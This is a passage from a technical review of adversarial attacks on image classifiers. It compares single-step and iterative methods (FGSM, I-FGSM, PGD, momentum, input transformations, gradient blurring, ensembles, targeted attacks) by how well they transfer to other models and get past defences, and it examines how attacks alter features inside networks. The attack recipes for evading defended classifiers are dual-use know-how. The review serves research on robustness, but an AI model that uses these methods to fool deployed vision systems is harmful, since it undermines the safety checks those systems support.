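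With α = 0.1 and m = 10, the factor multiplying γ is 1.0 for λ = 0 and (1.4¹⁰ − 1)/4 ≈ 7.0 for λ = 4. The table shows how this factor changes when the attacker divides the same total step size of 1 into more steps.

| Curvature λ | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Limit of many tiny steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

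Each step in a direction where the loss curves makes the slope in that direction steeper, so the next step goes further that way. The iterative attack therefore concentrates on the directions in which this particular source model's loss curves most sharply.

### Why the comparison must match attack strength

Suppose the gradient has a component of 1 along each of two directions, one with λ = 4 and the other with λ = 0. One step produces the perturbation (1, 1), and ten steps produce (7.0, 1.0), which is five times as long. The sum of interactions, δᵀHδ, is 4 for the single step and about 195 for the ten. If we shrink the ten-step perturbation to the single-step length, it becomes (1.40, 0.20) and its sum falls to 7.8. The change of direction therefore only doubles the interactions, and the rest of the increase comes from the extra length.

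Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore match the attacks by either total step size or Euclidean length before comparing them. They prove that, in the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, the iterative perturbation has interactions at least as large as those of the single-step one under both conditions. The 2020 paper had already reported this pattern in ImageNet measurements with perturbations of equal size.

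### What the derivation leaves out

The formula describes an attack that adds up raw gradients, but I-FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign. They move every pixel value by α at each step, however steep the slope, so the perturbation's growth cannot compound as it does in the formula. With steps of ε/T, sign changes between steps make I-FGSM's perturbation shorter than FGSM's. With raw gradients and upward curvature, the iterative perturbation is instead longer than the single-step one.

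Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that, with very small steps, the gradient's sign roughly approximates the gradient itself in a complex network. Their argument is more convincing for attacks with a Euclidean budget, which divide the gradient by its length, changing the size of each step but not its direction. The derivation also ignores clipping to the budget.

Another difficulty is that many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network built from them is linear within small regions of the input space, and its second derivative does not exist at the boundaries between them. The 2022 derivation assumes that the perturbation does not significantly change which units are active. Under this assumption, all the curvature comes from the loss function applied to the network's scores, and no λ is negative.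 But a real attack may cross many boundaries. To check their own assumption that the entries of H are small, Wang, Ren and colleagues had to replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation, and they used networks trained on CIFAR-10, not ImageNet.

### When the source's curvature matters to the target

The derivation covers only the source model, so a conclusion about transfer also needs an assumption about the target. The example compared two perturbations of equal length, (1, 1) from one step and (1.40, 0.20) from ten. On the source, the first raises the loss by 4.0 and the second by 5.5. On a target with the same gradient but no curvature, they raise it by 2.0 and 1.6, so the single-step attack is stronger. If the target also has the same curvature as the source, the ten-step attack is stronger, as it is on the source. More steps therefore reduce transfer only if the two models' gradients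 are more alike than their curvatures.

To explain why models might disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that different networks recognise a given class in similar ways but often rank different wrong classes second. If the source's second choice for a picture of a cat is "dog", the attack will mostly push the image towards "dog", which may not work on a target whose second choice is "horse". They prove, under further assumptions, that a single-step perturbation has smaller interactions when the source spreads its probability more evenly over the wrong classes. An attack on such a source mainly weakens the correct class, so it should transfer better. The argument is plausible, but the claim about transfer rests on the assumption about second choices. The mathematical results concern interactions on the source and do not prove that transfer must fall.

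The penalty on interactions provides some indirect evidence. Wang, Ren and colleagues attacked ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 together, with and without the penalty. The penalty raised success against Inception v4 from 60.5% to 78.0%, but lowered it against DenseNet-201 from 96.8% to 94.0%. DenseNet-201 is a deeper version of DenseNet-121 and probably shares more of its curvature than Inception v4 does, so a close fit to the source may have helped there.

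### Changing the number and size of the steps

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, ran I-FGSM on an ImageNet ResNet-18 with one to five steps. They set ε to 16/255 and the step size to ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so the total step size was always the same. Two steps were enough to fool the ResNet-18 on every image. But on the other models, which included three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a single step succeeded more often than four or five.

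They concluded that gradients computed near the original image transfer better than those further away. They tested this with four schedules that made the early steps larger than the later ones. Compared with equal steps, these schedules raised the average success rate on the other models by only 2.7 to 3.0 percentage points, and all four still transferred less well than FGSM.

The exponential schedule suggests that the length of the perturbation matters more than their explanation implies. Each step is about 2.7 times as large as the next, so the first uses about 63% of the budget. Because the remaining 37% cannot undo that step, every pixel value ends on the same side of its original value as it would under FGSM. The two perturbations differ only in how far some pixel values move, so FGSM's advantage over this schedule must come from moving them the full distance.

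An earlier paper, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), compared FGSM with a five-step attack on 5,000 ImageNet images that every network in the test classified correctly. It used two ResNets, two DenseNets and two VGG networks, with ε = 15. The five-step attack transferred better in 22 of the 30 pairs of source and target. FGSM transferred better in the other eight, which were every pair with a VGG source and a ResNet or DenseNet target.

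The two studies got opposite results even on the same target architectures. With ResNet-18 as the source, Wu and colleagues found that five steps raised the success rate from 36.9% to 43.4% on ResNet-101 and from 41.1% to 49.2% on DenseNet-121. In the 2023 experiment, one step did better than five on both targets.

The experiments differ most clearly in step size. Wu and colleagues used five steps of 5 with a budget of 15, so a pixel value could take one step in the wrong direction and still reach the limit, unless that step was the last. In the 2023 experiment, one wrong step out of five leaves the value at 0.6ε. The larger steps probably produced longer perturbations, which would also fit the finding of Zhang, Benz and colleagues that I-FGSM transfers better with more steps when the step size stays fixed. Neither study compared perturbations of equal length, so neither isolates the effect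 of recomputing the gradient.

The results of Wu and colleagues fit the premise about shared curvature in one respect. Five steps raised the success rate over FGSM by an average of 24 points between networks of the same family, but by only 6 points between networks of different families. They concluded that the better choice of attack depends on how similar the source and target are. But similarity cannot fully explain the results, because five steps helped in attacks from ResNets on VGG networks and hurt in the opposite direction.

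The curvature argument also implies that perturbations of equal length should transfer differently if their directions differ. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' matched-length test, where transfer was nearly equal. However, the test used a length close to the maximum the budget allows, so most pixels must have changed by nearly +ε or −ε, which left the methods less room to differ.

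Transfer can also improve at first and then decline as an attack runs longer. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that a momentum attack run for 100 steps transferred best partway through. In their main comparisons, they therefore evaluated each baseline attack at its best step, which they chose for each image using the results on the other images. So stopping too late cannot explain why plain PGD did worse than PGD with the interaction penalty.

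An attacker can also keep the later gradients but give them less influence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a ten-step attack that updates two copies of the image with steps of increasing size. One copy follows the current gradient, as in I-FGSM, while the other follows the average of all gradients so far and becomes the adversarial example. The attack's average success rate was 92.5%, 19.4 points higher than I-FGSM's.

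## Iterative attacks redesigned to transfer

Wu and colleagues found that five steps transferred better than one in 22 of 30 comparisons, which contradicts the 2016 ImageNet result. The two studies used different networks, step sizes and ways of counting, and other experiments help narrow down which of these mattered. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to change the iterative attack by adding momentum, randomly transforming the image at each step, blurring the gradient or attacking several source models at once. With these changes, iterative attacks usually transfer better than plain FGSM, although some of the changes also help single-step attacks.

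### What differed between 2016 and 2018

Different ways of counting transfer do not explain the disagreement. The 2016 rates covered only images that had fooled the source, while Wu and colleagues counted every attacked image. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also counted every attacked image and set ε to 15, but they kept the 2016 rule for the steps and used three Inception designs and one ResNet as sources. On 5,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM in all 24 pairs of source and target.

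Small steps alone do not explain the disagreement either. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used steps of one brightness level, as in 2016, but took 100 of them. This attack transferred better than FGSM in 14 of 20 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had a VGG source and a ResNet or DenseNet target. With the 20 steps and budget of 16 used in 2016, a pixel value can reach its limit only if no more than two steps go in the opposite direction. A hundred steps allow far more reversals. The disagreement may therefore come from the total distance the steps can cover, from the choice of networks or from both.

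### Averaging the gradient over noisy copies

Wu and colleagues blamed poor transfer on small, rapid fluctuations in the source's loss. They reasoned that two accurate models should have similar decision boundaries on a large scale, but that the gradient at a single point also reflects ripples peculiar to one model. To smooth these out, they added random noise to the image m times and averaged the gradients:

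G = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(x + ξᵢ, y)

Each ξᵢ is a separate sample of noise. Averaging the gradient over more noisy copies brought the source's direction closer to the target's own gradient. In one example, a small step along ResNet-34's averaged gradient changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but a large step along the part of the plain gradient perpendicular to that average did not.

They tested the averaging with both single-step and iterative attacks, which gives an estimate of how much iteration adds. The table shows success rates on the target, averaged over the same 20 pairs of networks.

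| | Plain gradient | Average over 20 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 39.5% | 65.0% |
| Iterative | 47.4% | 71.6% |

The plain iterative attack takes 100 steps, and the averaged one takes five steps that each average 20 gradients, so both compute 100 gradients per image. Averaging adds about 25 points to both the single-step and iterative attacks, while iteration adds only 7 or 8. From VGG sources to ResNets and DenseNets, the averaged single-step attack did slightly better than the averaged iterative one, at 50.6% against 49.4%.

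### Momentum

A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 competition with an iterative attack that remembers its earlier gradients. Later papers call it MI-FGSM. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* gives its update rule:

g₀ = 0,  gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The denominator, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients get. With μ = 0 the rule reduces to I-FGSM, and with μ = 1, the usual choice, every earlier gradient counts equally.

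Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 3, 2, −1, −2 and −1 over five steps. I-FGSM moves the value up twice and down three times, so it ends one step below where it started. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 5, 4, 2 and 1, which is always positive, so MI-FGSM moves the value up all five times. The team credited the attack's success to steadier directions and to its ability to escape poor local maxima of the source's loss. Momentum also makes the perturbation longer, as in this example, which is consistent with the lengths Chen and colleagues measured. The extra length may account for part of the gain.

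Xie, Zhang and colleagues compared momentum with their own method, which randomly transforms the image. The table gives success rates averaged over their four source networks. For each source, the undefended targets are the other three source networks, and the defended targets are three networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with ensemble adversarial training.

| Attack | Source | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
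|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.3% | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.2% | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.3% | 41.4% | 10.7% |
| I-FGSM with random transformations | 98.7% | 36.9% | 6.6% |
| I-FGSM with both | 98.7% | 65.3% | 18.5% |

Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its success rate on undefended targets and tripled it on defended ones, so the modified attack outperformed FGSM on both. Its success rate on the source model stayed above 99%, which shows that an attack that nearly always fools its source does not necessarily transfer poorly.

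### Random resizing and padding

At each step, the diverse-inputs attack (DI) of Xie, Zhang and colleagues transforms the image with probability 0.5, enlarging it from 299 × 299 to a random size below 330 × 330 and placing it at random on a black 330 × 330 background. It then computes the gradient with respect to the original pixels, through the transformation if there was one, and takes an ordinary I-FGSM step. The perturbation must therefore keep working when the image moves or changes size slightly.

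The idea comes from data augmentation, in which altered copies of the training images help a network to generalise. Several of the same researchers had previously used random resizing and padding as a defence, which came second of 107 in the 2017 competition. The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same images have similar decision boundaries, so a perturbation that survives small transformations is more likely to cross another network's boundary, but they left testing this hypothesis to later work.

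Used alone, the transformations beat FGSM on undefended targets but not on defended ones. Combined with momentum, they beat it by 41 points on undefended targets and 11 points on defended ones. A higher transformation probability improved transfer further but reduced success on the source model.

### Blurring the gradient

Most of the remaining difficulty lay with defended networks. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, found that these networks relied on different parts of an image from ordinary ones. They wanted a perturbation less tied to the exact regions that mattered to the source, so they proposed to attack many shifted copies of the image together by maximising

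Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y)

Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weight wᵢⱼ is smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, so each step would need 225 gradients.

To avoid this cost, they assumed that the gradient computed at a slightly shifted image is nearly the same as the gradient at the original. The exact calculation shifts each copy's gradient back and takes the weighted average. Under the assumption, this amounts to shifting a single gradient in 225 ways and averaging the results:

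∇ₓ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x), y) ≈ W ∗ ∇ₓJ(x, y)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which here replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack thus blurs the gradient before taking its sign, which adds almost no computation.

The derivation has a weakness. Dong and colleagues supported its assumption by showing that small shifts barely change the loss. But if shifts did not change the loss at all, the gradient would shift with the image, so shifting it back would recover the original gradient and the average would not be blurred. The case for blurring therefore rests on its experimental results.

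Dong and colleagues tested eight defences, including the three adversarially trained networks and several methods that clean or transform the image first. The table shows average success rates with ε = 16. The first two columns average the results from attacking four source networks separately, and the last two give the results from attacking all four at once.

| Attack | One source, plain | One source, blurred | Four sources, plain | Four sources, blurred |
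|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14% | 28% | 21% | 36% |
| Momentum | 20% | 37% | 46% | 73% |
| Diverse inputs | 29% | 49% | 62% | 82% |

With one source model, blurring the gradient doubled FGSM's success rate against these defences. With blurring, this single-step attack did better than the ten-step momentum attack and about as well as the ten-step diverse-inputs attack, neither of which used blurring.

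Blurring is less useful against undefended networks. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used a ResNet-50 source, blurring lowered the momentum attack's average success on seven undefended networks from 34% to 31%, but raised it on five defences from 32% to 38%. FGSM averaged 29% on both groups.

### Attacking several source models at once

An input that fools several models is more likely to fool another. To attack K models together, the Tsinghua team averaged their logits, the scores that a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities:

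l(x) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(x)

The weights wₖ add up to 1. The attacker computes the loss from the combined scores and follows its gradient as if there were only one model. Other methods average the models' probabilities or losses.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, attacking four source models instead of one raised plain FGSM's success on the defences by 8 points and the momentum attack's by 26. One likely reason is that a single step can only follow a compromise between the four models' gradients, while an iterative attack can keep adjusting the image until it fools all four.

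The gain extends to undefended targets with a different architecture. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack fooled four vision transformers on 23% of images on average when ResNet-50 was the only source, and on 54% when the sources were four convolutional networks. FGSM, with ResNet-50 as the source, fooled them on 16%. The benchmark does not include FGSM with several sources.

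For the untargeted track in 2017, the Tsinghua team combined momentum with eight source networks, four of them adversarially trained. Its attack caused errors in 78% of trials against the submitted defences, compared with 35% for FGSM, the best of the organisers' baselines. Transfer does not account for all of these errors, because the second-placed defence, for example, used a publicly available network that was also one of the eight sources.

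### Large steps and small steps

In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) combined momentum, random transformations and blurring in an attack on Inception-v3. They ran it for 50 steps at each of ten step sizes from 1.6 to 16, with a perturbation budget of 16. The attack worked better with large steps on three undefended networks and with small steps on three adversarially trained ones.

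They argue that an undefended target's loss is so similar to the source's that even coarse steps lead to a point where both are high. An adversarially trained target's loss is less similar, and they believe that only small steps can find such a point. They did not measure this similarity. The argument is also incomplete, because a finer search of the source's loss should help less when the target's loss is different.

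As the attack ran for more steps, its success on the defended networks first rose and then fell, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. They countered this by setting a random tenth of the pixel values to zero before computing each gradient. With this change, success on these networks was 15.5 points higher after 200 steps than after ten.

In an earlier test by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, attacks that combined momentum with random transformations worked better with small steps. But they reduced the number of steps as the step size increased, so the attacks with large steps also computed fewer gradients.

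### Making another model choose a particular class

Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer because the target model must make the specific mistake that the attacker chose. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes a test in which one team ran ten-step targeted attacks on single networks using 1,000 images. The attacks generally made the source network predict the chosen class. They also lowered the accuracy of other networks, but almost never made them predict that class. The Tsinghua team, which won the targeted track, saw no targeted transfer either, so it attacked a selection of commonly used networks. Its score of 40%, twice that of the best baseline, probably came largely from defences that used those same networks.

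Wu and colleagues ran a 20-step attack on two source models together, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121, with a perturbation budget of 20. It produced the chosen class on ResNet-152 for 11.6% of images and on VGG-13 for 2.6%. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of each image raised these rates to 37.1% and 10.5%. The best step size was about 15, three-quarters of the budget. With steps of 5, a longer attack transferred less well, perhaps because it overfitted to the source models.

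A ten-step attack with momentum still transfers poorly from a single source network when it aims for a chosen class. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that this attack produced the chosen class for 98.1% of images on its ResNet-50 source, 0.2% on DenseNet-121 and none on seven other networks. Their own attack also takes ten steps, but before each one it averages 20 gradients from points near the current image. It finds each point by moving a random distance in the direction of the previous gradient. This attack produced the chosen class for 28.6% of images on DenseNet-121, 3% to 9% on four other undefended networks and about 4% on three adversarially trained ones.

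Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300 steps, but more steps alone did not make the attacks transfer well. When the standard attack was run on four convolutional networks at once, each of the four transformers assigned the chosen class to fewer than 1% of the images.

Changing the loss improved transfer, and richer transformations improved it much more. The Logit attack directly raises the chosen class's score, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss also pushes down competing classes, which may differ between models. From ResNet-50, the Logit attack produced the chosen class for an average of 20% of images on three other convolutional networks and 11% on the transformers. L2T, which learns at each step which combination of transformations to apply, reached 83% on the convolutional networks and 74% on the transformers.

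Most defences still blocked targeted attacks. L2T produced the chosen class for 87% of images on a defence that removes noise before classifying, but for less than 3% on each of the other four. The only exception in the benchmark is OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations. Its reported rates are 36% to 70% on the defences, but only 13% to 34% on undefended networks other than the source. Wang and colleagues do not explain why the rates are higher on the defences, and they describe all the targeted attacks in that comparison as having limited effect on defences.

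### Convolutional networks and transformers in 2026

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much better the redesigned untargeted attacks transfer than FGSM and I-FGSM. The table gives average success rates for attacks generated on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255. Every attack except FGSM takes ten steps.

| Attack | Source | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
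| FGSM | 49% | 45% | 16% | 29% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 29% | 12% | 25% |
| Momentum | 100% | 50% | 23% | 32% |
| Momentum with diverse inputs | 99% | 65% | 41% | 38% |
| MEF | 99% | 94% | 82% | 60% |
| OPS | 100% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

MEF is the strongest of the attacks that change only how the gradient is calculated. It searches for a point where the source model's loss is high and stays high nearby. Its success fits the curvature argument, since the loss curves little around such a point.

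The benchmark's overall averages understate I-FGSM's disadvantage because they include the source model, on which I-FGSM succeeds twice as often as FGSM. Excluding the source model widens FGSM's lead from less than 3 points to 7.

Momentum adds only 7 points to FGSM's average on transformers, so the large gains there came from later methods. Transfer also depends on which model is the source. Niu and colleagues found that momentum attacks crafted on ResNet-50 fooled a vision transformer on 11.8% of images, while those crafted on the transformer fooled ResNet-50 on 41.7%.

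The best attacks also compute far more than one gradient in each of their ten steps. The attack by Niu and colleagues needs 200 per image. Wang and colleagues note that many recent methods gain transferability through extra computation, and they recommend that researchers report how much they use. Their benchmark does not include a single-step attack that averages gradients over many copies of the image. In the 2018 experiments by Wu and colleagues, such averaging improved transfer much more than iteration did, so averaging may explain more of the newest iterative attacks' lead over plain FGSM than repeated updates do.

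## Whether attacked inputs take on the features of another class

A transfer rate counts errors on a second model but doesn't measure which features the attacked image produces in either network. An attack on a photograph of a dog might produce features like those of a real car, or it might disturb the dog's features just enough for "car" to get the highest score. In the second case, a defence that combines several layers or kinds of features can use those that still support "dog" to outweigh the wrong label. Most of the evidence comes from iterative attacks, which greatly change the features in the last layers but usually leave the original class recognisable in the middle ones. Few experiments include a single-step attack for comparison.

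### Three senses of crossing into another class

The claim that an attack turns an image into another class can mean three things:

1. The network's output label changes.
2. The features just before the output land among those of real examples of the other class.
3. The features in the middle layers do so too.

Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the other two. The last step of most image classifiers is linear, so if h is the vector of last-layer features, class c gets the score w_c·h + b_c and the highest score wins. To change the label from the correct class y, an attack only has to move h until some wrong class c satisfies

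(w_c − w_y)·h + (b_c − b_y) > 0

Suppose a network has two features, a score for "dog" and a score for "car". Real dogs have features near (10, 0) and real cars near (0, 10). One attack might move a dog to (1, 9), close to the features of real cars. Another might move it to (10, 11), which also changes the label to "car" but leaves the dog score intact, and no real car has such features. Both attacks count equally toward the success rate.

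### Reconstructing an image from attacked features

Feature inversion is a way to see what a layer's features still contain. It searches for an image z that gives nearly the same features as the attacked image x′:

minimise over z: ‖Φ(z) − Φ(x′)‖² + R(z)

Here Φ computes the features of the chosen layer, and R is a penalty on images that look unnatural.

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, applied this method to ImageNet networks attacked with PGD. The images reconstructed from attacked features looked much like those reconstructed from clean ones, both at a late block of Inception-v3 and at successive layers of VGG-16, even though the attack on VGG-16 targeted the least likely class. They concluded that deep features keep high-level information about the original image even when the network confidently mislabels it.

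"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" argues that earlier attacks leave features of the original image in the later layers because their objective involves only the output scores. Its own attack changes activations at every layer, weakening those that were above the local average on the clean image and strengthening those that were below it. After this attack, images reconstructed from the later layers no longer resembled the original.

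The inversions are weaker evidence than they appear. The attacked image is a perfect solution to the inversion problem and looks like the original to a person, so the method alone would produce some resemblance to the original. The feature disruptive attack shows that the reconstruction can fail, but the comparison uses only a few example images.

Measured distances give a less one-sided result. For 1,000 images at ε = 8, Ganeshan and colleagues computed the cosine distance between the clean and attacked features that enter ResNet-152's output layer. These features cannot be negative, so the largest possible distance is 1. Three versions of PGD gave distances of 0.37 to 0.60, and the feature disruptive attack gave 0.81. On Inception-v3 the gap was much smaller, with 0.41 to 0.51 for PGD and 0.55 for the feature disruptive attack. PGD therefore changes these features considerably. The comparison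 does not include the typical distance between clean images of different classes, so we cannot judge from it whether PGD moves the features as far as another class.

A test with image captions also suggests that part of the information survives. The researchers attacked Inception-v3 and gave the images to a captioning system built on a fine-tuned copy of that network. CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 103 to 48 under PGD and to 5 under the feature disruptive attack. White noise scored 3. Imperfect transfer to the fine-tuned copy may explain some of what survived, since PGD lowered the score more, from 95 to 32, when the researchers attacked the captioning system directly.

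### How far the original label falls

Ganeshan and colleagues also proposed two measures based on how a network ranks the classes. The old label's new rank is where the originally predicted class ranks after the attack. The new label's old rank is where the class predicted after the attack ranked before it. If an attack only swaps the top two classes, both ranks are 2. The table gives averages over the misclassified images for ResNet-152, which distinguishes 1,000 classes. Each attack took five steps with ε = 4.

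| Attack | Images misclassified | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD away from the predicted class | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD favouring the strongest rival class | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature disruptive attack | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The three versions of PGD differ only in their objective, but they leave the original class at very different ranks. When PGD pushes the image away from its predicted class, that class falls far down the ranking and a fairly similar class replaces it at the top. Aiming for the least likely class puts a dissimilar class first but leaves the original class nearer the top. The original class's rank also depends on the attack budget. On a network trained with a form of adversarial training, pushing away from the predicted class moved that class to rank 78 with five steps at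 ε = 8 and to rank 302 with ten steps at ε = 16.

All of these attacks are iterative. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, included FGSM in a similar comparison. Their fooling rate at rank K is the share of images whose original label drops out of the top K classes. They measured it for K from 1 to 100 on 10,000 images the networks had classified correctly, with ε = 10 for FGSM and PGD. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, on a scale from 0 to 1.

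| Network | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| VGG-19 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

DeepFool is an iterative attack that searches for the smallest change to an input that will alter its predicted label. It almost always swapped the top two labels, and it never pushed the original label below third place. Taking many steps therefore does not push the original label far down the ranking unless the attack continues after the prediction has changed.

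PGD's larger areas could result from fooling more images than FGSM, rather than from demoting the label further in each fooled image. The fooling rate at rank K is the share of images that the attack fools multiplied by the share of fooled images whose old label falls below rank K. If FGSM fooled 40% of images, its area could not exceed 0.40 even if all their old labels fell to last place. Averaging over fooled images only, as Ganeshan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

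Mopuri and colleagues also measured how far the new label was from the old one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. FGSM fooled the networks less often than PGD, but the labels it produced were comparatively far from the originals. PGD often made the networks confuse similar classes. In a test of GoogLeNet on 800 photographs of dogs, they reported that strong attacks such as PGD changed the label from one breed to another at rates above 85%, although dogs make up only about 12% of the classes.

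These results are compatible with the inversions. An image can lose nearly all the evidence for one breed while the network still represents it as a dog. Lowering the score w_y·h also requires moving the 2,048 features in ResNet-152's last layer along only one direction. Inversion uses all the features, so the picture may remain recognisable after its label has fallen hundreds of places in the ranking. This explains only part of the result, because the cosine distances show that PGD's changes are too large to be confined to that direction.

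### Where the last-layer features land

Plots of the features seem to support the second claim. In *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023) used t-SNE, which places points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 96.2% of clean images correctly, 31.4% under FGSM and none under PGD. PGD-attacked images of horses and trucks lay far from their own classes, inside the clusters of other classes. In a second plot, attacked images from one class grouped by the wrong label they had received.

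A t-SNE plot can mislead, however, because it places every point somewhere on the plane, even one that resembles no class, and because it distorts long distances. Wang, Deng and colleagues do not state which layer they plotted, and they did not plot FGSM examples.

Their nearest-neighbour test avoids the flattening. It replaces the output layer with a vote among the 50 training images whose features just before the output are closest to those of the input. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under PGD, the vote was correct for 47.5% of images and the ordinary output for 45.6%. The vote therefore favoured a wrong class for about half of the attacked images. This is direct evidence that an attacked input's last-layer features can be close to those of another class's examples, but the test covered only defended networks.

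Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, took 100 feature vectors from each of 1,000 images at four depths of a ResNet-50. In the undefended network, the clean and attacked vectors hardly overlapped after the last block, so the attacked features did not resemble those of any normal image. In an adversarially trained network, the two sets matched closely. They inferred that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network turn one kind of normal feature into another, while attacks on undefended networks create new kinds of features.

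The choice of vectors may explain the disagreement about undefended networks. Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the features at single image positions and coloured them as clean or attacked, without regard to class. Wang, Deng and colleagues plotted one point for each image. Features that are abnormal at many positions could still average to a vector near those of another class. Siddiqui and Breuel also attacked images of many classes, while Wang, Deng and colleagues attacked only one class at a time, so the plots contained different mixtures of points. A large set of attacked points can form its own region in a t-SNE plot more easily than a small one.

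### Reading the class at every depth

Linear probes give the clearest evidence on the third claim, which concerns the middle layers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained a probe at each layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They then attacked the full classifier on 128 images with ε = 8/255, choosing a wrong target class for each.

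The probes' accuracy on attacked images dropped only slightly at most depths but collapsed in the very last layers. The probability of the target class rose only in those layers. Probes at the middle layers still classified an image of a dog as a dog, even when the network's final output was "car".

In a second experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used 512 attacks on individual probes at five depths, from the first layer to the last. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer but much less at distant ones. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and an attack on one group had little effect on the other two. The researchers used this result to build a defence that combines the predictions of many layers.

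An attack on an early layer can spare the later ones, even though they receive all their information through it. A probe uses only certain directions in the feature space, so an attack can move the features across the probe's boundary along directions that the later layers largely ignore. The probe then fails while the network still works. Each attack's objective also involved only one probe and did not reward disturbing other layers, so the experiment does not rule out a single perturbation that fools all the layers at once.

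Evidence from early layers is harder to interpret. Probes there are less accurate even on clean images, so an attack can reduce their accuracy by less. A linear probe may also keep favouring the original class when the features as a whole have become abnormal.

Other measures also show the damage growing with depth. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) classified images by their nearest neighbour at each layer. Accuracy at the first layer was similar for clean and attacked images, and at deeper layers it approached the accuracy of the final output. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) summarises work by Cianfarani and colleagues, who compared the overall representations of clean and attacked images. In undefended networks, the two were very similar in the early layers and had almost nothing in common by the last one. The similarity score does not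 show which class, if any, the attacked features come to resemble.

Siddiqui and Breuel's retraining experiments seem to contradict the idea that attacks spare the early layers. Retraining only the early layers of an ordinary network on attacked images made it much more robust, while retraining only the late layers did not. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from the first seven layers.

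Both findings can be true. A small disturbance in an early layer may leave the correct class easy to read there and still grow as it passes through the network. Blocking the disturbance early would then protect the output, even though the wrong class becomes visible only near the end. Siddiqui and Breuel's plots fit this account, because the attacked features already differed from clean ones after the first block, and far more after the fourth.

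### Attacks aimed at the middle layers

Ordinary attacks may leave the original class in the middle layers simply because their objective does not involve those layers. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* describes an attack that does target them. For each chosen layer l and class c of the source network, the researchers trained a small neural network to estimate the probability that the layer's features belong to that class. The attack then changes the image by δ to maximise

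p(target class | f_l(x + δ)) + η · ‖f_l(x + δ) − f_l(x)‖₂ / ‖f_l(x)‖₂

The function f_l computes the features of layer l. The first term pulls the features towards the target class, and the second, with weight η, pushes them away from their starting values. This feature distribution attack is unrelated to the feature disruptive attack, although both are abbreviated FDA.

The researchers attacked DenseNet-121 and tested the resulting images on ResNet-50. All attacks took ten steps with ε = 16/255, and each image had a target class chosen at random from 1,000. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

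| Attack | Any error on the target | Chosen class on the target | Share of errors that are the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the output | 21.4% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Momentum on the output | 45.5% | 2.2% | 5% |
| Middle layer, towards the target class | 64.3% | 18.1% | 28% |
| Middle layer, also away from the original class | 91.9% | 23.4% | 25% |
| Middle layer, also away from the original features | 81.7% | 30.9% | 38% |

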